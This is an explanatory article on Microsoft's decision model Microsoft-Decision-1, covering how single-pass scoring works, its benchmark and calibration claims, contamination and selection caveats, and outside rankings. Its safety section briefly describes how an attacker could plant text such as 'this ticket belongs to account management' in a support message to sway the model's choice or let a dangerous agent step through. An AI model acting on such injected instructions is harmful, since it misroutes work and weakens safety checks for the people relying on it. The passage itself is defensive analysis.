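# Microsoft-Decision-1: benchmark results, speed comparisons and pricing

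## What is Microsoft-Decision-1, and what did Microsoft claim for it?

Microsoft-Decision-1 is an AI model that chooses from a fixed list of answers. A developer sends it a piece of text, a question and the possible answers, and it returns a probability for each answer. Developers call this a decision model, to distinguish it from generative models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which write their own answers piece by piece. Microsoft released Microsoft-Decision-1 on 9 October 2026, less than four weeks after a small AI company, TypeSafe AI, introduced the category with a model named Jev.

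The model mostly runs inside other software, where no person reads its output. Microsoft's launch post, *Microsoft-Decision-1* (Jaloza, 2026), lists its purposes as routing, classification, prioritization, verification and workflow control. Much of the demand comes from agents, programs in which an AI model carries out a task over many steps. An agent must answer many small questions along the way, such as which tool to call next or whether a step is safe to run. Developers have mostly sent those questions to large general-purpose models, a practice that Nopanen (2026), in *Microsoft-Decision-1 available in Microsoft Foundry*, likens to "hiring a novelist to sort your mail".

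### One support ticket, three destinations

Microsoft (2026) illustrates the task with a customer who writes, "I was charged twice for my subscription." Before anyone can reply, the company's software has to send the message to billing, technical support or account management. The request to the model has three parts. The situation is the customer's message, perhaps with some account details. The question is which team should handle the ticket, and the options are the three team names.

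The model returns a number for each option. In a hypothetical case, billing might get 0.91, account management 0.07 and technical support 0.02. The numbers add up to one because the ticket can go to only one team. A program can pick the option with the largest number and act on it immediately, without having to interpret a sentence.

The program also uses the top option's probability to decide whether a person should review the ticket. The developer sets a threshold, say 0.90, and the program forwards every ticket whose top option clears it. This one does, so it goes to billing without human review. If billing had received only 0.55, the program would have put the ticket in a queue for a person. *Microsoft's new model helps AI agents judge their next move* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the same use of the scores, in which an application can act, defer the decision or ask for a review. As Nopanen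 notes, the developer can also add "cannot tell" to the list, so that the model can assign probability to that option when the message contains too little evidence.

The right threshold depends on how serious mistakes are. Suppose sorting a ticket by hand takes one minute and fixing a misrouted one takes ten. If the top option has probability p, forwarding the ticket automatically takes (1 − p) × 10 minutes of work on average, which is less than one minute only when p is above 0.9. If fixing a misrouted ticket took a hundred minutes, the threshold would be 0.99.

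All of this assumes that the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often its answers are right. If it is, roughly nine in ten of the tickets whose top option scored about 0.9 went to the right team. If only seven in ten did, automatic forwarding in the example would take an average of three minutes a ticket, three times as long as sorting by hand, and nothing in the output would show the problem.

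Calibration is different from accuracy. A model that gave its top option 0.6 every time and was right six times in ten would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not distinguish clear tickets from doubtful ones. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft advises developers to test both the model and their thresholds on examples that resemble their intended use.

Routing a ticket is a multiple-choice question. The model also answers yes/no questions, such as Nopanen's example "Does this reply promise the customer a refund?", with a probability between 0 and 1. For a rating question, it places the input on an ordered scale, such as incident severity from cosmetic to critical. Microsoft also lists rubric-based grading, in which the model scores another AI system's response, or an agent's action, against written criteria. One request can include several questions about the same text, so a help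 desk could route a ticket, rate its severity and check for a repeat contact all at once.

*Microsoft-Decision-1 as a judge in Foundry Evaluations* (Kim and Qardahji, 2026) explains that Microsoft-Decision-1 returns a probability for every possible answer. The model doesn't give the developer a reason, whereas a generative model used to judge other models' work writes a paragraph. The probabilities are enough for a program, but a company that has to show why it made a decision needs something more.

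The programmer Simon Willison found the same gap in Jev uncomfortable. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, describes asking Jev whether each city in the San Francisco Bay Area was a "Good city?" Cupertino ranked first and East Palo Alto last, and nothing in the output explained why. Willison grants that generative models can give unreliable accounts of their own choices, but a bare number comes with no account to assess. A developer can still change the input and see how the number changes, and Willison points out that hundreds of such trials on Jev cost only a few cents.

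### One pass instead of many

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of words, and providers bill by the token. Goedecke (2026), in *Jev means structured output is interesting again*, explains that a generative model processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel but produces its answer one token at a time, running once for each. Even a very short answer in a format that software can read takes several runs, because the model must produce the opening bracket, the label and the punctuation before the word that gives the answer.

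A decision model uses single-pass scoring. It runs once over the situation, the question and the options without writing any text, and the software around it reads off a score for every option.

The last step is a small piece of arithmetic. At the end of each run, an ordinary language model has a raw score for every token that could come next. To make a decision out of this, the software keeps only the scores that belong to the options and turns them into probabilities with a formula known as the softmax:

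p(option) = e^(score of that option) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all the options

When exponentiated, raw scores of 5.0 for billing, 2.4 for account management and 1.2 for technical support become about 148, 11 and 3.3. Dividing each by their total, about 163, gives the values of 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 for the ticket above. A developer can also train a small output layer to produce the option scores directly, instead of using next-token scores.

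None of this requires a new kind of network, a point Goedecke made against Jev within days of its release. A developer can fill in the start of an ordinary generative model's answer and have it produce a single token from the permitted choices, which recovers most of the speed. Goedecke still expected a model trained only for such answers to do better than an ordinary model used this way.

A generative model can write out intermediate steps before it answers, which helps a great deal on hard questions. A decision model scores the options in a single pass, so it cannot do this. Goedecke expects this to limit decision models to about the level of generative models that answer without reasoning first. Decision models can also still make mistakes when choosing from a fixed list. TypeSafe AI advertised that Jev cannot hallucinate, and Jev indeed cannot return a team that is not on the list, but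 it can choose the wrong one, for example by sending the double charge to technical support.

Developers gain time through lower latency, which is the time from sending a request to receiving the answer. Latency adds up in a chain of decisions. In an example from Microsoft's launch post, an extra 100 milliseconds on each of 20 consecutive decisions makes the whole workflow two seconds slower. Because latency varies from one request to the next, testers usually report the median, or P50, meaning that half of the requests are faster. A few very slow requests can raise the average but barely change the median.

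### Where the category came from

Diogo Almeida, who had worked at OpenAI on the research behind ChatGPT, founded TypeSafe AI and spent two years developing its first model out of public view. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) announced Jev on 14 September 2026 as a "System One model". *Jev and LLMs* (Ibryam, 2026) traces that name to Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, where System 1 is quick judgment and System 2 is slow deliberation. Willison preferred "decision model", the name Microsoft uses.

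Jev already had most of the features that Microsoft's model would have. It took a "state" (the text or record to judge) and any number of questions, and it answered yes/no, choice and score questions with numbers. Almeida put its response time at 70 to 500 milliseconds. TypeSafe AI charged $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output, the same price Microsoft would set in October. Almeida attributed the quality of the probabilities to a training method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, which trains a model to give calibrated probabilities rather than answers that people prefer or a program can verify, as the usual methods do.

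TypeSafe AI did not release Jev's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and at first admitted users only through early access. Other developers responded by building their own versions. Willison's post, written a week after the announcement, mentions Kev, a set of open models in three sizes. Its makers started from Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family, and the largest version has nine billion weights. Microsoft chose the same family and size for its own model.

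Park's (2026) survey on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR, *Jev와 유사한 오픈소스 결정 모델에 대한 정리*, draws on a tracker that listed 66 items connected with reproducing Jev. Eleven are explainers, comparisons or arguments that the idea was old. Eighteen of the other 55 use the trick Goedecke described, reading the option scores out of an existing model with no new training. Another 33 train an existing model further or add an output layer for decisions, and four start from diffusion models, which fill in many parts of an output at once. According to the tracker's notes, reading scores from a model without further training copies Jev's format and speed but not its calibration. Calibration is the main reason to train a decision model if a developer means to rely on thresholds.

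### The release

Larger companies soon followed. *Microsoft, Jev 호환 API의 결정 모델 Microsoft-Decision-1 출시* (2026), another PyTorchKR post, places Microsoft's model after one from Liquid AI and also mentions an entry from OpenAI. Microsoft adopted Jev's request format, including the last part of the web address that a program calls, so developers who had built on Jev could try the new model with few changes. Microsoft does not distribute the weights. Customers use the model through Microsoft Foundry, the company's platform for building and running AI applications, or through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. The launch post listed OpenRouter as "coming soon", and the model was available there by 12 October.

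Microsoft made the model by post-training Qwen3.5-9B, which Alibaba publishes with open weights. Post-training means training a finished model further for a particular purpose. Microsoft-Decision-1 accepts only text, up to 32,768 tokens, and returns its scores as JSON, a standard format for passing data between programs. Microsoft tuned it mainly for English and evaluated it in more than 20 other languages, but not in Finnish or Swedish. Nopanen tells Nordic customers to test it on their own data first.

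It is unclear whether the October release was a preview, a version that a company offers before it considers the product finished. Microsoft's catalogue of Foundry models labelled Microsoft-Decision-1 "Preview", but the model's own page in Foundry showed "Generally Available, version 1" when Nopanen opened it around 12 October, and Pogorelec also reported general availability. Customers could deploy the model in either case. The "public preview" that Kim and Qardahji announced in November was for using the model as a judge inside Foundry's evaluation tool, not for the model itself.

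Microsoft's claim about accuracy rests on blind benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, on which testers compare models. It is blind if the developer says that it kept the set out of the model's training, so that the model cannot score well by having seen the answers before. The headline claims were these:

| Subject | Microsoft's claim | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
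| Accuracy | Highest in a comparison on 36 blind benchmarks with nearly 150,000 questions | Jaloza |
| Speed | Fastest model measured, with a median latency about 35 times shorter than GPT-6 Sol's | Pogorelec |
| Price | $0.042 per million input tokens, with output free | Nopanen |

At launch, Microsoft also said it would soon rebuild the model on others, including its own MAI models and OpenAI's. Microsoft released the successor, Microsoft-Decision-1.1, on 18 November 2026, but built it on Google's Gemma 4 26B A4. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) lists Microsoft-Decision-1.1 as generally available.

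## What does first place on 36 blind benchmarks mean?

Microsoft-Decision-1 averaged 83.5% accuracy over the 36 benchmarks, ahead of every other model in Microsoft's comparison. Jev 1.13.0 averaged 82.3%. Microsoft showed these scores only in charts in its launch post. The PyTorchKR post on the release reproduces them and gives the exact number of questions, 147,137.

The runner-up cannot have scored below Jev, so Microsoft's model won by at most 1.2 percentage points. It made about 12 fewer mistakes than Jev per thousand questions (165 instead of 177). If both models were as accurate on a help desk's tickets as on the benchmarks, a help desk that forwards every ticket without review and spends ten minutes fixing each misrouted one would save about two hours per thousand tickets by choosing Microsoft's model over Jev.

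### The models in the comparison

Microsoft chose the seven rival models and the benchmarks, some public and some private. Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions are commercial. The other five are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Quyet-1.0-Large, Surogate Rune 26B-A4B, deck-31B, H2O-Lightning-4B and Strands-Decider 2B. Going by their names, these range from two billion to 31 billion weights. Microsoft's model started from one with nine billion.

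All seven are decision models. GPT-6 Sol, the generative large language model (LLM) in Microsoft's speed claim, is not among them. In its launch post, in Jaloza's version of 9 October, Microsoft promises that the model will "outperform both LLMs and other decision models". The 83.5% average is relevant only to the comparison with decision models, so a developer who now uses GPT-6 Sol cannot tell from it whether switching would raise or lower accuracy.

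Microsoft claimed the highest accuracy as soon as it published the post, but the accuracy and calibration charts also left out Jev, the model that started the category, so readers of the first version couldn't compare the two. Microsoft later added Jev to both charts, with an editor's note, and its own model kept first place.

Another useful comparison would be with the unmodified Qwen3.5-9B, using the method in Goedecke's post for reading option scores out of an ordinary model. That would show how much of the 83.5% came from Microsoft's training and how much Alibaba's model could already do. The difference might be small. *Jev와 유사한 오픈소스 결정 모델에 대한 정리* lists scores from early October on the Decision Index, a public leaderboard with 38 benchmarks. Google's Gemma 4 31B, with nothing added except a decoding method, scored 57.33, and Jev scored 57.91.

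Microsoft-Decision-1 did less well on calibration, placing third with a score of 92.2. Two of its seven rivals produced probabilities that matched their results more closely. For a developer who automatically forwards tickets when the probability is above 0.90, the calibration ranking may matter more than the accuracy ranking.

### First on average, not on every benchmark

Microsoft claims the "highest accuracy in our 36-benchmark comparison", which describes one overall result, and the chart behind the claim shows an average. Some press reports describe a broader win. *速度是GPT-6 Sol的35倍！微软推出高速决策AI模型，36项测试准确率第一*, by 鲍 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that according to Microsoft the model ranked first on all 36 benchmarks. Europa Press' *Microsoft lanza Microsoft-Decision-1, un modelo basado en Qwen* (2026) stays close to Microsoft's wording and reports the highest accuracy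 across 36 tests.

The small size of the lead also makes it unlikely that Microsoft's model won all 36 benchmarks. Its average advantage over Jev is only 1.2 points, so it would have needed a small advantage on nearly every benchmark. Two models from different developers rarely differ so evenly, because each has its own strengths, such as spotting spam or judging whether a document supports a claim.

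If the gap between the two models follows a normal curve around 1.2 points, with an assumed standard deviation of 5 points, about two thirds of the gaps would lie within 5 points of the average. Microsoft's model would then win about 60% of the benchmarks, or 21 of the 36, and Jev would win the other 15. A developer whose task resembles one of those 15 would do better with Jev despite the overall ranking.

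### What "blind" covers

Microsoft says that it kept the 36 benchmarks "blind from training", and that statement covers the work Microsoft did itself, which was post-training.

According to the model card in Foundry, Microsoft post-trained the model on public datasets that had gone through its process for approving open data, and on synthetic data it generated itself. Microsoft used no customer data. If it kept the benchmark questions out of both the public and synthetic data, the model could not have learned their answers during post-training.

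But Alibaba had already put the model through a much longer stage of training. Developers train models like Qwen3.5-9B on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, where public benchmarks circulate, often with their answers. If Alibaba's training text contained some of these questions, the model may have memorized the answers before Microsoft began post-training, and keeping the questions out of post-training would not erase them.

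A developer that assembles all the training text can search it for test questions. Microsoft AI's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Data Card* describes this kind of check for a different model. Microsoft AI removed near-duplicate passages across all its data sources, then removed material that overlapped with the benchmarks it had set aside for testing ("eval decontamination"). For Microsoft-Decision-1, Microsoft started from Qwen3.5-9B, a finished model whose training text Alibaba had chosen.

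A fairly small leak would be enough to matter. Imagine that Microsoft's model would have scored 82.3% without any leak, the same as Jev, but that it remembered the answers to some share of the questions and got all of those right. On those questions its accuracy would rise from 82.3% to 100%, a gain of 17.7 points. To lift the overall average by 1.2 points, the share would have to be

1.2 ÷ 17.7 ≈ 0.068

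or about one question in fifteen, provided that the remembered questions were spread evenly over the benchmarks and no harder or easier than the rest. None of this is evidence that a leak took place. It shows how little leakage would account for the whole lead.

Leaked benchmark data could also have raised the rivals' scores. Microsoft can vouch for its own post-training but not for the training of seven models from other developers. If a rival model was trained on one of the public benchmarks, its score there would be too high, and Microsoft's true lead over it would be larger than the chart shows.

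The private benchmarks give some protection against leaked answers, since Alibaba is unlikely to have collected unpublished questions. If Microsoft's model led by as much on the private benchmarks as on the public ones, leaked answers probably would not explain its first place. But outsiders cannot rerun a private benchmark or check its answers for mistakes.

A model can also score higher on a benchmark without having seen its test questions. Many public benchmarks come with a separate training portion, which the same people labelled under the same rules. A model trained on this portion can learn how those people applied the labels, such as where they drew the line between a complaint and a question, and it will score better than a model without that training. It is unclear whether Microsoft's public training datasets included such portions.

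Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark through selection. A team usually trains several versions of a model and releases the best one. If it compares them on the benchmarks it later reports, it will tend to pick a version that happens to suit those benchmarks, and the reported average will be somewhat too high. This can happen even if the questions were never used in training. The usual safeguard is to choose the version using one set of questions and report its results on another.

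### How much a lead of 1.2 points is worth

Even without leaks, part of a small lead may be luck. There are two kinds of luck, and the large number of questions protects against only one of them.

A model might do well because the questions in a benchmark happen to suit it. With other questions of the same kind, its score would be slightly different. The usual measure of this is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the score on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For a share of right answers p on n questions, it is

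standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With p = 0.835 and n = 147,137, this is 0.00097, or about 0.1 percentage point. (The formula treats all the questions as one pool. An average over benchmarks of very unequal size would have a somewhat larger error.) Jev's score has about the same error. The error of the difference between the two scores is about 0.14 point if their errors are independent, and smaller if the models tend to miss the same questions. The lead of 1.2 points is more than eight times as large, so luck with the questions cannot plausibly explain it.

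Luck with the choice of benchmarks is harder to rule out. Microsoft could have picked 36 others, and each would have favoured one model or the other by some amount. For this purpose the comparison consists of 36 results, however many questions each contains. If the gap between the models varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, as above, the error from the choice of benchmarks is

5 ÷ √36 ≈ 0.83 point

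which is about eight times the error in a single model's score from the choice of questions. Adding another 100,000 questions to the same 36 benchmarks would do nothing to reduce it.

A lead of 1.2 points is only about one and a half times this error. Imagine that another tester draws 36 fresh benchmarks from the same general pool. The new set has an error of 0.83 point too, so the two results typically differ by 0.83 × √2, or about 1.18 points. A swing of 1.2 points against Microsoft would put Jev level, and under a normal curve a swing at least that large has a probability of about 15%. The answer depends heavily on how much the gap varies:

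| Assumed standard deviation of the gap | Error from the choice of 36 benchmarks | Benchmarks Microsoft-Decision-1 would win against Jev | Chance that 36 new benchmarks would put Jev ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.33 point | about 26 of 36 | under 1% |
| 5 points | 0.83 point | about 21 of 36 | about 15% |
| 10 points | 1.67 points | about 20 of 36 | about 31% |

Anyone with both models' scores on each of the 36 benchmarks could replace the assumption with the real figure. The calculation also treats Microsoft's benchmarks as a random sample, which they were not. A company's view of which tasks are relevant shapes both the benchmarks it chooses and how it trains its model. That can bias a comparison even if the company doesn't intend to mislead.

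The way a tester calculates the average can change a ranking too. One method takes the accuracy on each benchmark and averages those figures, so that every benchmark counts equally. Another pools all the questions, so that a benchmark with 9,000 questions counts nine times as much as one with 1,000. Here is a made-up case with two models:

| | Spam detection (9,000 questions) | Ticket routing (1,000 questions) | Average by benchmark | Average by question |
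|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 90% | 85% | 81% |
| Model B | 82% | 84% | 83% | 82.2% |

Model A ranks first when scores are averaged by benchmark and Model B ranks first when they are averaged by question, even though each model's answers are the same in both calculations. Averaging by benchmark makes sense for someone who wants a model that can handle many kinds of task. Averaging by question makes sense only if the number of questions in each benchmark reflects how often that task comes up in practice. It seldom does, because the size of a benchmark mostly depends on how easily its makers could collect examples.

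Microsoft's 83.5% is an average over the 36 benchmarks, which suggests that each benchmark counted equally. The phrase can also mean that all the questions were pooled, which gives benchmarks with more questions more weight. The lead is about a point, so the weighting could determine which model comes first.

### Robustness and safety

Microsoft also tested how stable the answers are. A model that sends a ticket to billing should still send it there if the developer rewords a description or lists the teams in a different order. Language models often fail this kind of test because any change in the text changes the numbers they compute. *Decision model benchmark* (Bennett, 2026), which compared eight other decision models for Arize AI two days before Microsoft's release, also included sensitivity to prompt wording.

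鲍 reports that Microsoft altered requests in eight ways, and that the model changed its decision in 1.3% of cases on average. The decision never changed when Microsoft reworded the descriptions of the options or reversed their order. If only those two changes had no effect, the other six flipped about 1.7% of decisions on average (1.3 × 8 ÷ 6), and one of them could have flipped considerably more.

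How much a result of zero shows also depends on how many requests Microsoft tried. By a common rule of thumb, something that never happens in n trials could still have a true rate as high as about 3 ÷ n. After 1,000 requests without a flip, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

Small rates add up in long workflows. If an agent makes 20 decisions in a row, and minor differences in wording give each one an independent 1.3% chance of flipping, the chance that at least one flips is 1 − 0.987^20, or about 23%. Whether a flip does harm depends on the step. A flip in the choice of a search tool may delay the agent by a second, while a flip in a check on whether to delete a file could be serious.

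The flip rate can also miss changes that affect what a program does. Suppose a rewording lowers the double-charge ticket's billing score from 0.91 to 0.88. Billing is still the top option, so the decision has not flipped, but the score is now below the 0.90 threshold and the ticket waits for a person. To catch this, a developer would have to measure how far the probabilities move, especially near the threshold.

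Stable answers can still be wrong. Microsoft's model gets about one in six benchmark questions wrong, but changes only 1.3% of its decisions when the wording changes. If the two tests used similar questions, the model must repeat most of its mistakes when a question is reworded, so a developer who asks the same question in several ways and looks for disagreement would catch few of them.

Microsoft tested the model's safety with 5,250 requests from 11 benchmarks. The requests covered harmful content, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) and prompt injection (instructions an attacker hides in text the model has to process). Europa Press reports that the model rejected all three kinds of material and remained useful for harmless requests.

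A decision model only assigns probabilities to answers, so it can't write a refusal as a chatbot can. "Rejecting" a harmful request presumably means choosing the option that flags or blocks it. Similarly, an attacker can't use prompt injection to make the model write anything, but could end a support message with "this ticket belongs to account management" to try to raise that option's score. If the model decides whether an agent's next step is safe to run, a successful injection could let a dangerous step through.

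Judging a safety test like this requires both the share of harmful requests the model caught and the share of harmless ones it wrongly blocked. A model that blocked every request would score perfectly on the first measure but be useless. Neither 鲍 nor Europa Press gives either figure. The number of requests can't replace them, since a model that handled 99% of the 5,250 correctly would still have failed on more than 50.

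### The successor's wider test

In November, Microsoft used a much larger set of benchmarks for Microsoft-Decision-1.1, the model's stronger successor. The company reports an average accuracy of 78.8% on 102 benchmarks with more than 385,000 questions, all held out from training. It sorted the benchmarks into nine categories of ability, and the new model came first in seven.

Averaging over the larger set of 102 benchmarks makes the result less dependent on which benchmarks were chosen. If the gap between two models again varies by 5 points from benchmark to benchmark, the error from that choice is 5 ÷ √102, or about 0.5 point instead of 0.8. "Blind" still has the same limits, because Microsoft can keep the questions out of its own training but had no control over Google's earlier training of the underlying Gemma model.

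The successor's average of 78.8% can't be compared with the earlier model's 83.5%, because the two come from different benchmarks. Scores can depend heavily on which benchmarks are used. Jev scored 82.3% in Microsoft's October comparison but 57.91 on the Decision Index, which uses other benchmarks. The new model could even have improved by 1.5 points on the original 36 benchmarks, to 85%, if those were among the 102. An average of about 75.4% on the other 66 would then bring its overall average down to 78.8%, and the drop would be entirely due to harder questions.

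Microsoft says the new version is more accurate than Microsoft-Decision-1, but it does not give the original's score on the 102 benchmarks where the new version scored 78.8%, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Microsoft also changed the underlying model from Qwen3.5-9B to Gemma 4 26B A4, so even a known improvement would not show how much Microsoft's own training for decisions had contributed.

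## Do outside tests also rank it first?

JevBench, an outside benchmark that the site Benchmark Heaven builds and runs, ranked Microsoft-Decision-1 seventh of 14 decision models on 10 October, the day after Microsoft released it. The PyTorchKR post on the release gives the model's score as 70.8, against 77.1 for Jev and 73.5 for OpenAI Decisions, which runs on GPT-6 Luna. Microsoft's own comparison had placed both below its model.

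All 14 were hosted models that stayed within cost and latency limits set at roughly Jev's level. The six models ahead of Microsoft's were therefore direct competitors, rather than slow or expensive models that used extra computation to improve accuracy.

### What JevBench measures

Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class decision models* (2026) sets out the rules of version 1.2, with results from 20 September, before Microsoft's release. It covers 21 systems and 534 decisions in four tiers. A weighted average of a model's accuracy in the tiers gives its "intelligence" score, as Jev's results show:

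| Tier | Decisions | Weight | Jev 1.13.0's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 72 | 14% | 100.0% |
| Standard | 96 | 28% | 99.0% |
| Judge | 146 | 28% | 94.5% |
| Hard | 220 | 30% | 74.1% |

0.14 × 100.0 + 0.28 × 99.0 + 0.28 × 94.5 + 0.30 × 74.1 ≈ 90.4

Jev made one mistake in the first 168 decisions, so the easy and standard tiers can barely separate the best models. Most of the difference between them must come from the hard tier, where ten points of accuracy add three points to the intelligence score.

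In version 1.2, intelligence is only a quarter of the final result. The other three quarters are calibration, speed and cost, each on a scale from 0 to 100 on which a cheaper model gets a higher cost score. JevBench combines the four with a geometric mean:

JevBench Score = (intelligence × calibration × speed × cost)^(1/4)

A geometric mean punishes one weak score more than an ordinary average does. Here are two invented models with the same calibration and speed:

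| | Intelligence | Calibration | Speed | Cost | Ordinary average | JevBench Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 80 | 80 | 45 | 75.0 | 72.3 |
| Model B | 76 | 80 | 80 | 62 | 74.5 | 74.1 |

Model A is far more accurate and has the higher ordinary average, but Model B ranks first on JevBench.

High cost lowered the ranking of GPT-5.6 Luna, a generative model from OpenAI that Benchmark Heaven ran with little reasoning. On 20 September it had the highest intelligence score of all, 96.8, but its overall score of 66.2 placed it 11th of the 17 ranked systems. It cost about six times as much per decision as Jev, which gave it a cost score of 28.5, compared with Jev's 52.0. With Jev's cost score and everything else unchanged, it would have scored about 77 overall and taken first place from Jev, which had 75.4. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came 15th for the same reason, despite an intelligence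 score of 96 and the best calibration of any ranked system.

A developer who cares less about price can change the four weights on the site and get a different ranking from the same measurements.

Price is unlikely to explain Microsoft's seventh place in the same way. The October ranking used cost and latency to decide which models qualified, then ordered them by a score called Capability. If that score leaves out price and speed, as its name suggests, the model came seventh because of its answers, its probabilities or both.

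Some of the gap could still be luck. On 534 questions, a score near 75% correct has a standard error of about 1.9 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2.7 points. If Capability behaves roughly like the percentage of correct answers, and the October test was about as long as September's, the 2.7 points between OpenAI Decisions and Microsoft's model could easily be chance. Jev's lead of 6.3 points is harder to explain that way. JevBench is too small to detect a lead like the 1.2 points Microsoft reported over Jev, but the gap it measured was considerably larger and in Jev's favor.

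JevBench rankings also go out of date quickly. *Jev와 유사한 오픈소스 결정 모델에 대한 정리* reports that by 5 October two newer models, Cygnet (73.7) and Winnow-12B (73.2), had passed Jev, then at 72.1.

### A crowded top on the Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a separate ranking called the Decision Index. Liquid AI has claimed that its model d1-ultra led the first version of this index by eight points. That version weighted four tests equally.

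Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced that version on 8 November. It dropped one of the four tests, on which most models already scored near the maximum, and cut the other three to a combined 40% of the score. Three new tests make up the remaining 60%. Nace AI's Drex Max v1.1 and Fastino Labs' GLiDE v1.2 led the new version with 73 points each, followed by Mammoth 27B with 72. No Liquid model was in the top three. On 7 December, Liquid AI's newer d1.3-ultra was close to the top with 76 points, level with Bison 31B and one point behind Subquadratic's Snap 1.3 (Artificial Analysis, *SubQ Snap 1.3 scores 77 on the Decision Index v2.1*, 2026).

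Microsoft is also on the index, but the legend of one Artificial Analysis chart for version 2.1 lists only the company, not the model, so the entry could be the original Microsoft-Decision-1, Microsoft-Decision-1.1 or both. Neither model was first on 7 December, when the three leaders Artificial Analysis named were all from other companies.

The index rewards something different from the plain accuracy in Microsoft's headline. For each question, a model gets

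50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²)

points, where p is the probability it gave to its chosen answer and c is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Take the support ticket that a model sends to billing with a probability of 0.91. If billing is right, the model gets 99.6 points, and if billing is wrong it gets 8.6. With a probability of only 0.55, it would get 89.9 points for being right and 34.9 for being wrong. A model loses little by being cautious about a correct answer, and a lot by being confident about a wrong one.

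Averaged over a whole test, the formula becomes 50 × (1 + accuracy − Brier score). The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. In a test on documents such as invoices and resumes, Cloudflare's Clef got 36% of the documents right and Celeris-1.1 Decision got 24%, but their Brier scores were 0.27 and 0.15. Both come out at 54.5 points:

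50 × (1 + 0.36 − 0.27) = 50 × (1 + 0.24 − 0.15) = 54.5

A model can even gain points while getting fewer answers right. Part of Snap 1.3's improvement over its predecessor came from a test of very hard academic questions that lets models decline to answer. Snap 1.3 attempted 22% of the questions, compared with 50% for the older version. Its accuracy fell from 9% to 2%, but its score rose because it guessed less.

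Rewarding that makes sense for developers who send doubtful cases to a person. But it means Microsoft's model could trail on this index and still get more answers right than some of the models above it, especially since it came only third for calibration in Microsoft's own comparison.

The document test is also stricter than an ordinary accuracy measure, because a model passes a document only if it answers all 15 questions about it correctly. Drex Max v1.1 got 97% of the individual answers right but passed only 63% of the documents, which is the rate you would expect if its mistakes were independent (0.97^15 ≈ 0.63). The generative model Claude Haiku 5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, got 99% of the answers right and passed 92% of the documents.

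Generative models, which Microsoft left out of its accuracy comparison, had the highest scores on the index in November. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 77 and GPT-6 Luna scored 76, while the best decision models scored 73. However, the generative models took far longer and cost far more.

### The Jev Decision Index has not scored it

The Jev Decision Index is an unofficial project run by apolinário, an engineer at the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The engineer started it because the makers of Jev's many imitators were each publishing results on different benchmarks. The index tests every model on the same 38 benchmarks and the same type of hardware, and its scoring code is public. On 5 October it listed 70 models, and no open model had passed Jev.

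Two weeks later, the index listed 173 open models plus Jev, which was by then in version 1.14 and ranked 13th. Microsoft-Decision-1 was not on the list. The index covers open reproductions of Jev, with Jev as the reference, and Microsoft does not distribute its model's weights.

The Stochastic Parrot's *Jev Decision Index* (2026), an article from a machine-run site, criticizes how the index calculates its main ranking. Public benchmarks make up only 20% of the "Full" score, while private tests of the same skills make up 50% and private tasks from new domains make up 30%. Only the maintainers can run the private parts, so outsiders can redo the arithmetic but cannot check whether the questions are fair or the answer key is right.

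The private tests change the order only moderately. When the site ranked the models on the public benchmarks alone, the same model came first and seven of the top ten stayed in the top ten. The two orders had a rank correlation of 0.979, where 1 would mean identical orders. But many models have nearly the same score, so a small change in score can move a model many places. The median model moved six places, 52 models moved ten or more, and one moved 35. Jev was 20th on the public benchmarks and 13th on the Full score.

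Private tests protect against leaked answers, and Artificial Analysis raised the private share of its index from 25% to 45% in November to make it harder to game. Microsoft's comparison also includes private benchmarks, but Microsoft ran those tests itself while ranking its own product.

### The winner depends on the task

In the Arize AI test of eight other decision models, Bennett used three tasks: spotting made-up claims in an AI system's answer, judging the quality of an AI system's output, and choosing a tool for an agent. The leading models were close on accuracy, and most of them changed their answers when Bennett asked the question in an unsuitable way. With scores that close, the tester's wording can decide which model comes first. Bennett ended by arguing for Clef 27B.

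Clef did badly in a small test that also included Microsoft's model. Zinner (2026), in *When to Use Jev (and Other Decision Models)*, compared Microsoft-Decision-1, Clef, the related Clef Flash and Perplexity's Decider on multiple-choice questions from which the right answer was sometimes missing. The models could say either that the answer was missing or that there was too little information to tell. All four recognized too little information in 12 of 12 cases. When the answer was missing, the results were these:

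| Model | Correct, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 12 |
| Clef Flash | 12 |
| Perplexity Decider | 9 |
| Clef | 4 |

This skill is useful for an agent, because a model that can't reject a bad list will pick one of the bad options. But the test has only 12 cases. If three mistakes fell at random among the 24 answers from Microsoft's and Perplexity's models, all three would fall on the same model about 22% of the time. Clef's eight mistakes are too many to explain by chance. A model that gets all 12 cases right could still fail about one such case in five over the long run.

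Another of Zinner's tests gave the models a rule and a set of facts and asked whether the facts were enough to settle the case. Clef Flash was the best at scoring answerable cases above unanswerable ones, and Jev was worse at this than all of the newer models. On this test, at least, Zinner's results support Microsoft's claim that its model beats Jev. But Clef Flash scored all 120 answerable cases below 0.5, the cutoff Zinner had fixed in advance, so a program using that cutoff would have rejected every one. It would need a lower cutoff to use Clef Flash's scores to decide cases.

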